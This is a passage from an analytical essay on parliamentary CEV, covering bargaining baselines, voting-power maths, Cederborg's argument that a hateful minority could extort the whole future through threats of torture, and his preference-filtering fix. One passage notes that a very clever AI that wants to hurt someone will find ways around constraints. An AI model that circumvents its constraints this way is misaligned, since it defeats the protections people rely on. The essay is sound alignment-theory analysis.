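|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a garden | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Build a workshop | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| No deal: one-third chance of garden, two-thirds of workshop | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Garden with a small workshop | 7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

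If the delegates make no deal, Ann's votes for the garden and the other two vote for the workshop. All three delegates expect those votes to lead to a lottery worth 3.7 on average to each person. The garden alone is worse than that for Steve and Carol, and the workshop alone is worse for Ann. The mixed plan is better than the lottery for all three people, so the delegates vote for it. If Steve's and Carol's delegates had known that the majority wins, they would have taken the workshop and left Ann with 1.

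Multiplying Steve's and Carol's utilities by ten has no effect here, although it changed the result when the AI added utilities up, because each delegate only compares an option's value with the lottery's value for the same person, and both rise tenfold.

The no-deal row is the random-dictator baseline, the result that the delegates expect if bargaining fails. Each delegate then votes for the world that the person he represents likes best, so each person has an equal chance of having her wishes carried out in full. Newberry and Ord distinguish their voting rule from a random dictatorship because their delegates bargain first and may vote for a compromise. The distinction is fair, but the baseline still determines which compromises the delegates will accept.

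Newberry and Ord give an example of how much a minority can gain. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her delegates care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty also care about pigs but not clams, ten care about all animals, and twenty represent a flat ban on pork. The pie is the first choice of the largest group, and linguine is acceptable to fifty delegates, more than any other dish. Newberry and Ord still think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because nobody strongly objects to it. The ten delegates who care about all animals would then get the only dish they find acceptable. The example doesn't contain enough detail to calculate the outcome, so this is their judgement of how the bargaining would probably go.

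### What the model leaves open

Bostrom called the parliament a kind of metaphor and admitted that it was under-determined. In the land example, for instance, a larger workshop might be worth 5 to Ann and 3.9 to each of the others. That plan would also be better than the lottery for everyone, and we can't work out from the model which of the two plans the delegates would choose.

The lottery trick can also produce a bad result. Suppose 28 of 100 delegates want option X and the other 72 think X is terrible. The 72 like three other options almost equally, and 24 of them vote for each. They believe a lottery will decide, so they see no point in uniting behind one option, which would leave X's chance at 28%. X then wins with the most votes, whereas a real lottery would have had a 72% chance of avoiding it.

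Newberry and Ord discuss how much the parliament should decide at once. If it takes up one question at a time, delegates can't give way on a question they hardly care about in return for winning a later one that matters a great deal to them. The resulting series of decisions may be worse by every delegate's standards than another series they could have had. Deciding everything at once solves this, but it is hopelessly complicated for a human being, though an extremely capable AI might manage it. Steve would certainly prefer one big decision, because his delegate could then give up influence over everything else to keep Steve as he is.

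### From moral theories to people

In 2016 Arbital proposed applying the parliamentary model to CEV. In parliamentary CEV (PCEV), the delegates represent people's extrapolated preferences instead of moral theories, and everyone gets an equal share of influence.

The change from moral theories to people matters for two reasons. First, a theory that Kira thinks is almost certainly false gets almost no delegates, but a person gets a full share however cruel or strange their wishes are. Second, people have preferences about each other, which moral theories do not. Some people want others to suffer, and their delegates will bargain for that.

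Arbital's main argument for the model concerns animals. A vegan may worry that most people don't share her concern, and that CEV will therefore do nothing for animals unless she seizes control of it. Arbital answers that once a superintelligence has made everyone rich, few people would get much out of hurting animals, so the majority wouldn't spend much influence on being allowed to do it. A small group that strongly opposes it could spend most of its influence on this one issue and win.

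This is convincing as long as the majority doesn't care much. Arbital accepts that a majority would win if it cared a lot. If 90% of people took enough pleasure in ruling over artificial people they were free to hurt, they could override even a determined minority. For that case, Arbital suggests a separate check by the people who contributed to the project.

The argument also depends on the minority being a group. Suppose, generously, that Ann would find living in a stranger's favourite world as bad as losing 80 years of good life. If defenders of animals are 1% of humanity, their votes look to her like a 1% chance of that loss. She would give up anything worth less than about ten months of good life to remove that risk, and a preference for hurting animals is probably worth less to her than that. Steve's vote alone looks like a 1 in 8 billion chance of the same loss, and she would give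 up only about a third of a second of good life to remove it. If changing Steve is worth more to her than that, his vote isn't enough to make her leave him alone.

A delegate has much more to bargain with if the person she represents most wants a world that would be far worse than death for everyone else, a weakness that Cederborg exposed in 2023. Steve only wants people to leave him as he is, so his delegate has very little to bargain with.

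If 60% of people would change Steve in their favourite worlds, his delegate starts bargaining from a 60% chance that somebody changes him, not from a default of being left alone, and has to negotiate that chance down. Even this starting point isn't guaranteed if the option with the most votes wins, as in Newberry and Ord's version. A deal that everyone except Steve supports will then win, even if it is worse for him than the lottery.

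The model does protect him from an opponent who feels strongly about everything. Newberry and Ord note that a theory can't gain influence overall by treating every question as extremely important, because its number of delegates stays the same. By the same reasoning, a fanatic who cares enormously about everyone's shoes, diet and prayers has no more total influence than Steve, and if the fanatic uses it all on shoes, he has none left for prayers.

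### Paying to be left alone

Yudkowsky had already tried out a similar idea in the comments under *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an anonymous post which argued that Arrow's impossibility theorem is also a problem for CEV. He imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend on outcomes, so that nobody can get everything just by having enormously strong desires. He also said it wasn't obvious that people should have to pay only to make things happen, and not to prevent them.

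If people must use their influence to prevent things, being disliked puts them at a disadvantage. Steve has to use his influence to keep his own character, while someone whom nobody has any wishes about can use all of hers to improve the world. Arbital accepts a similar disadvantage for the vegan, who might think it more just for the programmers to protect animals from the start, so that she could keep her influence for other things. But other people might disagree, and the programmers have no particular reason to favor her view over theirs.

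That seems reasonable when two people disagree about how to treat a third party, but less so when they disagree about how to treat one of themselves. Steve could complain that his budget is only nominally equal to Ann's, since he must spend some of it to be safe and she is safe without spending any. The obvious alternative is to protect him without making him spend anything, but that requires deciding which matters are his own. Sen and Gibbard had shown how much trouble that causes.

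### One person among 8 billion

In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky left open whether individuals would have anything like a vote. He was trying to extrapolate the wishes of a whole population, and he thought that most details of particular people might not affect the result. He wrote that he would like to know that his own choices had played a role, but guessed that CEV could work without this. To quantify one person's say, we need a definite rule, and the two simplest are a majority vote and a draw by lot.

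In a majority vote with an odd number of voters, one person's vote changes the result only if everyone else splits exactly in half. Lionel Penrose studied the chance of this shortly after the Second World War, when he was thinking about voting in the United Nations. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, go through the derivation in a paper about the Council of the European Union. Call the number of voters N, and let N = 2j + 1, so that there are 2j voters besides Steve. If each of them votes yes or no as if by tossing a fair coin, the chance that exactly j vote yes is

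(2j)! / (j! × j!) × (1/2)^(2j) ≈ 1/√(πj) ≈ √(2/(πN)).

With three voters, Steve's chance of deciding a question is exactly one half, because the other two disagree half the time. With 101 voters, it is about 8%. With 8 billion, it is about 9 in a million, so he would decide roughly one question in every 112,000.

Steve's chance of winning a draw by lot is 1 in 8 billion. The two figures measure different things, because the majority vote settles one yes-or-no question while the winner of the draw gets everything she wants. But both depend only on how many people there are, so neither rises when the question is about Steve.

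| | Steve's chance of deciding a question about Steve | Steve's chance of deciding a question about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly split majority vote | 9 in a million | 9 in a million |
| Draw by lot | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion |
| Each person decisive over her own affairs | certain | none |

The figure of 9 in a million assumes that people make up their minds independently and that each is equally likely to vote either way. Życzkowski and Słomczyński acknowledge that real voters aren't like this, but defend the assumption as reasonable for designing a future voting system, since the links between people's opinions vary from case to case and change over time. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance of casting a decisive vote is roughly proportional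 to 1/N, not 1/√N, because large elections are close less often than they would be if everyone voted by coin toss.

Steve's chance of casting the deciding vote falls sharply if the other voters lean even slightly one way. If each of them independently has a 51% chance of wanting to change him, his chance has about 695,000 zeros after the decimal point. The even-split figure is therefore far too high for a person whom most others are known to want to change. Usually we don't know in advance which way people lean. If every level of support from 0 to 100% is equally likely, his chance is exactly 1/N, the same 1 in 8 billion that he has in the draw.

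Bargaining can give Steve more say over himself than these figures suggest. People usually care more than strangers do about what happens to them, so his delegate will concentrate on questions about Steve while most other delegates use their influence elsewhere. This is the parliament's main advantage for him. But his extra influence comes from how much he cares, and anyone else who cares as much gets the same advantage. If Ann wants to change Steve as much as he wants to stay as he is, her delegate can use as much influence on the question as his can.

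## 2023: how a small hostile group could dominate the parliamentary version

Steve wants only to be left alone, so the other delegates in the parliament have little reason to offer his delegate anything. In 2023 Thomas Cederborg considered people at the opposite extreme, who want everybody else to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates are in a very strong position.

### The fanatics and the heretics

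The thought experiment in Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* starts with assumptions that favor PCEV. Each person has a delegate who represents her perfectly. The delegates vote only once, on which successor AI PCEV should build, because a parliament that takes separate votes on separate questions can end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

A small number of people in this world are fanatics who regard everyone else as a heretic and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as it can. They sincerely believe that heretics deserve eternal torture, and are not bluffing to get something else. They would think an AI that spared heretics was behaving wrongly.

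The fanatics most want the maximum punishment, which a very clever AI would design for each heretic separately. But they would choose a large chance of a lesser punishment over a small chance of the maximum.

The delegates then bargain. A fanatic's delegate believes that a lottery will choose the winner, so he sees a vote for the maximum punishment as a small chance of getting it. He will cast that vote unless somebody offers him something better. The heretics' delegates believe this too, so they see each of those votes as a small chance of the worst thing the AI can devise. According to Cederborg, they can prevent those votes only by agreeing that most heretics will also vote for the lesser punishment. If a heretic would rather have the lesser punishment than run the risk, her delegate has to agree, since he can't do any better for her. The lesser punishment then wins the vote, and PCEV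 carries it out.

The lesser punishment can still be extremely bad. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10^15 (a million billion) new minds for each heretic, designed so that she cares about them as much as possible. It subjects each mind to the most horrific treatment she can comprehend, for 10^15 subjective years. Her delegate accepts this because the AI can devise something far worse. On a scale from the worst possible outcome to her favourite one, the lesser punishment is so near the top that the rules treat her as almost indifferent between it and her favourite.

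The heretics' delegates give in to the risk of a lottery that never takes place. If they knew that the option with the most votes wins, they could all vote for a world without punishment and win easily. But without the false belief in the lottery, any bare majority could do as it liked.

### Putting numbers on the threat

Yudkowsky added a note about this to Arbital in 2023, with numbers that make it easy to check. Suppose 1% of people would create Hell for everyone but themselves. A good future is worth +1 to an ordinary person, Hell is worth −100 and nothing at all is worth 0. If the other 99% agree on what a good future is, the random-dictator baseline is worth this much to her:

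0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

A future worth nothing to her is slightly better than that, so her delegate will accept one. The hostile 1% can therefore demand all resources for their purposes in return for doing no harm.

If the worst world is worth −1,000,000 instead, the baseline falls to 0.99 − 10,000, or about −9,999. Her delegate would now accept a future worth −9,000, 90 times as bad as Hell in the first calculation.

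The same calculation shows how the hostile group's bargaining power depends on how much harm it wants to do. The last column of this table gives the most an ordinary person would sacrifice to avoid the lottery. Her delegate might be able to give up less.

| Value to everyone else of the world that 1% want most | Ordinary person's baseline | Most she would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the 1% simply take everything) | 0.99 | 1% of a good future |
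| −10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| −50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| −100 | −0.01 | all of it |
| −1,000,000 | −9,999 | all of it, and she would accept severe punishment as well |

People who would torture everyone else can get the whole future, even if they never torture anyone, while people who are merely greedy can get no more than their 1% share. Cederborg describes a milder case, in which a man wants everyone else punished but will drop the demand in exchange for a bonus that hurts nobody, such as extra influence over what happens to distant galaxies. His bonus grows with the severity of the punishment he wants.

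A reviewer of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* thought that some readers had focused on the 10^15 years of torture and missed that the problem also exists on a small scale. He suggested a case with two goods, cake and spanking, and five people, one of them a sadist. He gave no numbers, but if cake all round is worth +1 to each of the other four and a hard spanking is worth −5, their baseline is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and they will let the sadist eat all the cake. If the hard spanking is worth −10, their baseline is −1.2, and they will also accept a light spanking worth −1.

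If a fraction p of people are hostile, the others will give up their whole future once the worst world is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as a good future is good. That threshold is 4 for the sadist, 99 for Yudkowsky's 1%, 999 if one person in a thousand is hostile, and about 8 billion for a single fanatic among all of humanity.

### Fanatics who will settle for less

All this covers only what ordinary people would accept. For a bargain to happen, the fanatics must also prefer it to their 1% chance of having the maximum punishment imposed, and some wouldn't.

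Suppose a fanatic's satisfaction rises by exactly as much as an ordinary person's welfare falls. If the worst world is worth −1,000,000 to the ordinary person, the lottery is worth about −9,999 to her and about +9,999 to the fanatic. Any deal that is better than the lottery for her is worse for him, so no deal beats the lottery for both. The fanatics' delegates vote for the maximum punishment, the other 99% vote for a good future, and the good future wins because it has the most votes.

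Yudkowsky calls the hostile group "spoilants", people who sincerely prefer to invert other people's utility functions or to do things that happen to have the same effect. An exact inverter is the one kind of fanatic who can't strike a bargain. So the people who can take the whole future in his example must also want something else, such as the resources, and value it more than 1% as much as they value Hell for everyone else.

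Now suppose a fanatic's satisfaction grows only with the square root of the suffering, so that a hundred times the suffering pleases him ten times as much. The maximum punishment is worth 1,000 to him, and a 1% chance of it is worth 10. He will accept any certain punishment worse than −100 for each heretic, since the square root of 100 is 10. The heretics will accept any certain punishment down to about −9,999. Both sides therefore prefer every deal between −100 and −9,999 to the lottery.

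The parliamentary model doesn't determine which of these deals the delegates would choose. Under John Nash's standard rule in bargaining theory, they would choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The result is about −3,700 if the fanatics and the heretics count as two equal bargainers, and about −190 if the heretics' gains get 99 times the weight. Cederborg's lesser punishment is near the fanatics' end of the range, and he doesn't show that the bargaining would end there. But even the best deal for the heretics is as bad as Yudkowsky's Hell.

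Fanatics who refuse to compromise can also do harm. A good future wins only if the other 99% vote for the same one. If each of them voted for a different favourite world, a single punishment backed by 80 million fanatics would get the most votes.

### What Yudkowsky concluded

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in his note on Arbital, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He adds that anyone who can't be relied on to see this point and "scream about it" isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that this may include himself. He also thinks CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of present intelligence to attempt, however long they deliberated.

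Yudkowsky's concession is about the baseline. He doesn't reject the use of delegates or the idea that an AI should do what humanity wants. The flaw went unnoticed for about seven years after PCEV appeared on Arbital. Cederborg takes this as evidence that people's intuitions about alignment targets are poor and that other proposals may have faults nobody has seen. He thinks the danger from PCEV itself has mostly passed, because few people would now agree to a design that rewards hatred.

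Arbital's check by the project's contributors might have stopped the fanatics. The AI works out what everyone would want, then checks whether the extrapolated contributors find the result too horrible to allow. If they do, it starts again without the parts of people that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. If the extrapolated contributors reject the new result too, the AI shuts down.

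Most contributors would be heretics in the fanatics' eyes, so they would surely reject the lesser punishment, and the second attempt would leave out the fanatics' hatred. This seems to protect against Cederborg's case. But it gives the contributors special treatment, and it protects Steve only from outcomes that horrify them. The contributors might not be horrified by a deal that gave half of the galaxies to a hateful 1%, or by one that changed Steve's character.

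One commenter proposed excluding fanatics from PCEV. He conceded that excluding people makes an alignment target harder to agree on, but thought fanatics were too unpopular for this to matter. Cederborg replied that PCEV would then give the largest bonus to whoever remained who was most determined to hurt others. The table supports him, because if we exclude the people who want −1,000,000 for everyone else, an equally large group who want −50 can still demand up to 51% of a good future.

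### Is the worst world really that much worse?

Another commenter objected that the argument needs unbounded utility functions, in which outcomes can get worse without limit, and that these don't represent human preferences well. If a person's utility has a lower limit, the torture of 10^15 minds may already bring it close to that limit. The maximum punishment would then be barely worse than the lesser one, and a small chance of it wouldn't persuade anyone to accept the lesser one. He called the thought experiment a kind of Pascal's mugging, where somebody gets his way by threatening a harm so large that even a negligible chance of it seems to outweigh everything else.

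Cederborg answered that a chance of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, isn't negligible, though he regretted having written of a "tiny number" of fanatics. He conceded that the heretics would not agree to the lesser punishment if it were about as bad as anything could be, but he doubted that it would be. The heretic can comprehend everything in the lesser punishment, while the maximum punishment comes from an AI that uses all its creativity to horrify her and isn't limited to what she can comprehend. He compared this to a war between two equally clever AIs, one of which may use only strategies that a human can understand. He would bet on the unrestricted AI, even if it started with far fewer tanks.

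With 1% fanatics, the heretics accept the lesser punishment only if the maximum is at least a little more than 100 times as bad. Cederborg's comparison makes it plausible that the maximum is worse, but doesn't show that it is 100 times worse by the heretic's own utility function. If that function levels off as punishments get more severe, the AI's cleverness makes little difference. The objection is therefore a good one against the particular lesser punishment he describes.

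A lower bound on utility is much weaker against the general problem. A bound at Yudkowsky's −100 still lets 1% of people take the whole future. To make the problem small, the bound has to be close to zero. One commenter thought it might be, for minds designed to live well. He suspected that evolved creatures can suffer far more intensely than they can enjoy life, and that designed minds might have a more even range. If the worst world were worth only −1, the baseline would be 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the hostile 1% could get at most 2% of a good future. He wasn't very confident of this, and it doesn't help people who still have the minds they were born with.

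Cederborg also offered a variant that doesn't depend on comparing two degrees of torture. Half of the heretics are willing to convert and half are not. The fanatics want to punish both halves, but they will spare the converts if the converts' delegates vote to have the others punished. Suppose the worst world is worth −50 and life as a convert is worth 0.6. The willing half agree because 0.6 is above their baseline of 0.49. The fanatics have 1% of the votes and the converts have 49.5%, so the deal wins by 50.5% to 49.5%. The delegates of the unwilling half would try to outbid it, but the fanatics want little from that half except its conversion or punishment.

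### Forgetting people, or letting them leave

The commenter who objected to unbounded utilities also thought that CEV should make threats useless, so that nobody gains by trying to harm others. This would work on people who make threats only to get concessions, since they would stop if nobody ever conceded. But Cederborg's fanatics want the punishment for its own sake, so refusing to bargain doesn't remove their reason for voting for it.

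The same commenter proposed two rules. The first would let people ask the AI to delete all knowledge of them from other people's minds, so that nobody could have wishes about them. The second would have the AI rule out any outcome that contains someone who doesn't consent to being there, so suicide would always be possible.

Deleting the fanatics' knowledge of Steve wouldn't help him, as Cederborg pointed out, because they want to punish heretics as a class.

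The rule about consent is harder to dismiss. If Steve can always leave by dying, and being dead is worth 0 to him, then no world a fanatic creates can be worth less than 0 to him. His baseline is then at least 0.99, as it would be if the fanatics were merely greedy. Cederborg replied that the AI could carry out the lesser punishment even if the heretics were no longer around. In his example, the punishment falls on minds the heretic cares about, and her death wouldn't save them. But these minds would presumably not consent to being there either, so the rule forbids creating them unless the AI can design minds that agree to their own torture.

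Cederborg's other, stronger reply is that neither rule gives Steve any influence over which wishes about him the AI adopts. If most people want him to have a different character, his only choices are to accept the change or die.

### How many people want others punished?

Cederborg says the view that heretics deserve eternal torture is common. Religious doctrine is poor evidence for this, since people can believe that hell exists while hoping that nobody goes there. Many believers also don't think that everyone outside their religion is damned. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by Christianity Today (2021), a quarter of American evangelicals, and majorities of Catholics and mainline Protestants, said that people of other faiths can get into heaven.

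In a cross-cultural survey, researchers asked more than 1,000 people whether they would create a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and whether we ought to create hell if it didn't exist. About 10–14% of the American respondents and 16–19% of the Chinese respondents consistently agreed with such statements. The main results counted only people who agreed with the statement about hell, chose "Forever" from a list of 11 durations, and said that at least 1% of people should suffer this. Someone answering at random would choose "Forever" only one time in 11, so random answers alone can't explain figures this high.

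These are far larger shares than Yudkowsky's 1%, but agreeing with a statement has no consequences, and some of these people might balk if they had the power to act on it. They also want to punish people who deserve it, not necessarily everyone else. Suppose 10% of people each want endless punishment for 1% of humanity. If they all choose different victims, Steve's chance of punishment in the lottery is 10% of 1%, or one in a thousand, and he would give up his whole future to avoid that risk only if the punishment were more than 999 times as bad as a good future is good. If they all choose the same victims, those people face a 10% chance of punishment, and the other 99% of humanity face none.

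Milder hostility appears in experiments with money. Economists use a game called Joy of Destruction, in which two anonymous players can each destroy the other's money but gain nothing by doing so. In an interview with Nautilus, a researcher described two experiments on how people treat others when they vote as a group. Participants became neither more generous nor more selfish, but they became more willing to destroy another person's money for no benefit to themselves. The second, much larger experiment gave the same result and included a random-dictator condition to test whether majority voting or simply being in a group made people more envious. These results show that some people will harm a stranger for no material gain, though that is much milder than wanting someone tortured. In PCEV, even a mild wish to harm others improves a person's bargaining position.

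### What extrapolation might change

The survey measured what people say they want now, not what they would want if their wishes were extrapolated. One commenter guessed that no human would still be a fanatic after extrapolation, because people who advocate eternal torture are confused. This is plausible for a wish that rests on a mistaken belief. A man who wants heretics punished only because he thinks God requires it would give up the wish if he learned that God doesn't exist, or that God is more forgiving than he thought.

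But many of the people in the survey don't seem to be relying on such a belief. They agreed that we should create hell if there weren't one, and agreement was more common in China, where most people aren't religious. A plain conviction that wrongdoers deserve to suffer contains no factual error for the AI to correct. It might still fade with reflection, like the hatred of Yudkowsky's Fred, but nobody can extrapolate a person this way yet, so nobody knows how often that would happen.

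Extrapolation would have to remove nearly all of this hostility to make the parliament safe. If 10% of people start with such wishes and nine in ten of them change their minds, 1% of people are still hostile, which is Yudkowsky's figure. Even if 999 in 1,000 did, one person in 10,000 would still be hostile, and the others would give up their whole future if the worst world were about 10,000 times as bad as a good one is good.

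Knowing more could also make some people more hostile. Cederborg describes two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who both say they oppose all suffering. Todd means it, but Jeff mainly wants other people to have the right morality. He is patient with them because he assumes they would stop eating meat if they knew about factory farms. If the AI shows him that most of them would keep eating meat after learning all the facts and thinking it over, he concludes that they are bad people who deserve punishment.

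In everyday politics nobody can tell Todd from Jeff, and Cederborg thinks it is fair to treat everyone in a debate as a Todd. In the parliament, however, Jeff has far more bargaining power. Suppose Todd's favourite world is one without meat, which most people would value at 0.9, compared with 1 for a good future. If 1% of people are like Todd, the others will give up at most 0.1% of a good future to avoid the lottery. If 1% are like Jeff and want a punishment worth −50, the others will give up as much as 51%. Arbital's argument relied on a determined minority to protect animals, but most of that minority's bargaining power would come from its Jeffs.

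## 2023: a rule that ignores some preferences about a person

Cederborg had shown that a hateful 1% could take over the parliament. But if every way of combining people's wishes had this weakness, it would be no reason to reject PCEV in particular. So *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* also proposes a rule that removes it. When somebody has a preference about Steve, the AI takes it into account only if at least one of these is true:

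1. The preference counts as concern for Steve's wellbeing.
2. Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The AI ignores every other preference about Steve and applies the same rule to each person whose wishes it combines. The delegates still bargain and believe in the lottery, so majorities still have to make concessions to minorities. Cederborg calls this modified parliamentary CEV (MPCEV). Dworkin had dropped even friendly preferences about other people, and Harsanyi had at first dropped only malicious ones, but neither gave the person concerned a say in which preferences to drop.

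Cederborg writes of "some version of" the rule rather than a finished design. He says it points to a large space of designs, since people could define its terms in many ways, but he thinks almost any common-sense reading would stop the fanatics. The rule gives each person meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts, a property he considers necessary but not sufficient. For example, an AI could let Steve reject any preference about him and still flood his home because other people like lakes. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* later named this property Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence (SPADI). It says that it will often be unclear whether a proposal has SPADI, but that the property can be used to rule out proposals that clearly lack it.

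Cederborg argues for filtering what goes into the AI's goal, rather than simply forbidding the AI to hurt anyone, because a very clever AI that already wants to hurt Steve will be good at finding ways around any constraint. For example, if Steve cares little about himself, the AI can go after whatever he does care about. It is easier to protect him before the AI wants to hurt him. Goodin had a similar reason for laundering preferences. The argument is convincing for an AI that wants to hurt Steve, but it applies less to one that has no interest in him and finds him in the way.

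### A way to carry out the rule

Cederborg states the rule in one sentence and gives no procedure. The following steps are a reconstruction, and other steps would also fit his words.

1. Extrapolate each person and write down her utility function.
2. Split the function into parts: one for each person it concerns, and a remainder for things that aren't about anyone, such as rivers and distant galaxies.
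3. Test each part that is about a person. Keep it if it is concern for that person's wellbeing or if that person would approve of its being counted. Otherwise set it to zero.
4. Add the surviving parts back together and give the result to a delegate, who bargains and votes as in PCEV.

For Ann, Steve and Carol, the tests in step 3 might come out like this:

| | About Ann | About Steve | About Carol |
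|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's preferences | her own plans: kept | wants him punished: dropped | wants her healthy: kept |
| Steve's preferences | wants her to sing at his party, and she approves: kept | his own plans: kept | none |
| Carol's preferences | wants her to dress differently, and she objects: dropped | wants him to get well: kept | her own plans: kept |

In PCEV, Steve's influence comes from his row. MPCEV also gives him a say over everything in his column. The table for 8 billion people would have 64 billion billion cells.

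Steve's preferences about himself have to pass the test too, but they normally do, because he approves of them. If he smokes and wishes he didn't want to, he might disapprove of his craving. The AI would then ignore it, as Goodin would have wanted.

### Wishes that don't come apart

Step 2 assumes that a utility function can be split into separate parts for each person, which isn't always possible. Suppose Steve robbed a shop with Carol's brother, Bob. Ann doesn't mind whether the two men go to prison, as long as they get the same treatment.

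| Value to Ann | Bob goes to prison | Bob goes free |
|---|---|---|
| Steve goes to prison | 1 | 0 |
| Steve goes free | 0 | 1 |

If each of these numbers were the sum of a part about Steve and a part about Bob, the two diagonals would have the same total, because each diagonal would include Steve in prison, Steve free, Bob in prison and Bob free once each. But one diagonal adds up to 2 and the other to 0, so the numbers can't be split this way.

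We can't tell whether Ann's wish about Steve is hostile to him, because it depends on what happens to Bob. She wants Steve in prison if Bob goes to prison, and free if Bob goes free. The AI would have to know what will happen to Bob before it could test her wish, but the delegates are supposed to decide that afterwards.

The AI could treat the wish as about both men. Suppose Steve has an excellent lawyer and expects to go free, while Bob expects prison. Bob approves of Ann's wish because it might spare him prison, and Steve disapproves because it might send him there. If both men must approve for the wish to count, Steve's objection deprives Bob of support he wanted. If one man's approval is enough, a wish that Steve rejects may send him to prison.

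This gets worse as more people are involved. A wish for wealth to be spread evenly, or for the same law to apply to everyone, concerns 8 billion people. If it has to pass for each of them, a single person who would lose by it can block it.

The rule causes trouble even in a case as simple as a punch. Suppose Steve wants to hit Bob, and Bob wants him not to. Read literally, Bob's preference is about Steve as well as himself. Steve would enjoy hitting Bob and doesn't approve of that preference, so the AI ignores it. The AI also ignores Steve's preference, because Bob doesn't approve of it. Neither man's preference then gives the AI a reason to prevent the punch or to allow it.

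Cederborg surely doesn't intend this. A sensible version of the rule would treat Bob's wish as being about his own nose, which is his own affair. But then someone has to decide which facts about the world belong to which person, a division that Sen and Gibbard also needed before they could assign rights.

### The 1% case again

For wishes that do split, the rule deals with the fanatics. In Yudkowsky's example, 1% of people wanted Hell for everyone else, and this pulled an ordinary person's baseline down to −0.01. That wish is about people who don't approve of it, and it isn't concern for their wellbeing in any ordinary sense, so the AI drops it. The worst that a fanatic's delegate can still ask for is everything for himself, which leaves the others with nothing. If the other 99% again agree on what a good future is, an ordinary person's baseline is now

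0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

Her delegate will give up at most 1% of a good future, as he would if the fanatics were merely greedy. It no longer matters how bad Hell is. In general, if a fraction p of people are hostile, the baseline can't fall below 1 − p, which is above zero unless everyone is hostile.

The smaller cases change in the same way. The one sadist among five people could previously get all the cake, but now the others will give up at most a fifth of it. The bargain in which half the heretics convert and vote to punish the rest also fails, because punishment no longer satisfies any of the fanatics' preferences that count, so their delegates have no reason to give anything up for it. Jeff, the activist who wanted meat eaters punished, loses his advantage over Todd.

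However, the figure of 0.99 depends on how the delegates treat ties. With the fanatic's hatred removed, his delegate is indifferent between a world where the fanatic owns everything and the others are dead, and one where he owns everything and the others are in Hell. So the delegate could threaten to vote for Hell without losing anything. If every fanatic's delegate made this threat and the other delegates believed it, an ordinary person's baseline would go back to −0.01. A completely selfish person's delegate could make the same threat, even if that person had never hated anyone.

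The designers could prevent this with a tie-breaker. When a person would be equally content with several worlds, his delegate would have to vote for the one other people like best. Cederborg doesn't mention such a rule, but it would be a natural addition and wouldn't favour anyone. It might also raise the baseline above 0.99, since a person who would be satisfied with one galaxy would leave the others to everyone else.

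### What Steve can and can't stop

The rule also protects Steve from people who are not fanatics. Suppose the 60% of people who would change his character in their favourite worlds would do so only because they find him unpleasant. Under MPCEV, the AI ignores their wish because it is about Steve and he objects. His own wish to stay as he is then meets no opposition, so a very small influence is enough to secure it, and he can use most of his share on other things. This removes the disadvantage of being disliked, which remained under the parliament.

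Suppose Steve lives in a valley and 60% of people, who have never heard of him, want a lake there only so they can swim. Their preferences aren't about Steve, so he can't veto them, and his delegate starts from a 60% chance that the valley will be flooded. He can veto "I want Steve to leave the valley" but not "I want a lake in the valley", although he would lose his home if either were satisfied.

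People who hate Steve can't get around the rule by falsely claiming to like swimming, because Cederborg assumes that the AI extrapolates everyone perfectly. But if some of them do like swimming, that reason for the lake still counts.

Steve's veto therefore controls which wishes the AI uses, but not what the AI does with them. A right of Sen's kind would go further, because it could let Steve's preference decide between a world where his house is dry and an otherwise identical one where it is under water. The veto also cannot make anyone want to help him. If he needs something expensive and nobody else cares whether he gets it, he can bargain for it only with his own share of influence.

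### The same terms for everyone

Cederborg insists that his rule gives nobody special treatment. Steve, in his argument, is an ordinary person with no connection to the AI project, and the rule gives him no power that others lack. We can test a design for this by imagining that Ann and Steve swap all their preferences and circumstances. If the AI would then treat Ann exactly as it would have treated Steve, and the same holds for every other pair, the design gives nobody special treatment. Social choice theorists call this property anonymity. Majority voting, PCEV and MPCEV all have it, but a design that gave Carol a veto just because she is Carol would not.

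A commenter under *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* doubted that combining thousands of people's values could ever be so impartial. The commenter argued that it requires choices that depend on the designer's own values, so "the nominal society is just a society of you". This is true of both MPCEV, whose designer decided that people should have a say over preferences about themselves, and PCEV, whose designer decided that they should have to bargain for one. Anonymity prevents designers from naming themselves in the rule, but someone still has to choose it.

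Some proposed safeguards for CEV name specific people, usually to prevent disasters that equal shares would allow.

### The contributors' check

In one such disaster, which Arbital calls the "selfish bastards" problem, 90% of people want to rule over artificial people and hurt them. The AI's sponsors are among the other 10%. Arbital argues that fairness doesn't require the sponsors to hand over control, because fairness would have to include the artificial people. They also wouldn't be betraying any supporters, because in this scenario the 90% never supported the project.

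MPCEV wouldn't prevent this either. The rule protects only the people whose wishes the AI combines, and the artificial people don't exist yet, so they can't object. Extending the veto to future minds would create a new problem, because someone could ask the AI to create minds that approve of whatever he does to them.

Arbital's solution is to let the contributors to the project reject the result:

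1. The AI extrapolates everyone. It removes any worry that people have about the coming check, so that they don't adapt their wishes to it.
2. It extrapolates the contributors and gives them one vote, yes or no, on what everyone wants. They can't edit it. Those who contributed more have more weight, possibly depending on what they achieved, what they could have expected to achieve and how much of what they could have done they did.
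3. If the contributors say no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but discards any part of a person that, given unchecked power, wouldn't bother with what others want or care about their welfare.
4. The contributors vote on this fallback. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

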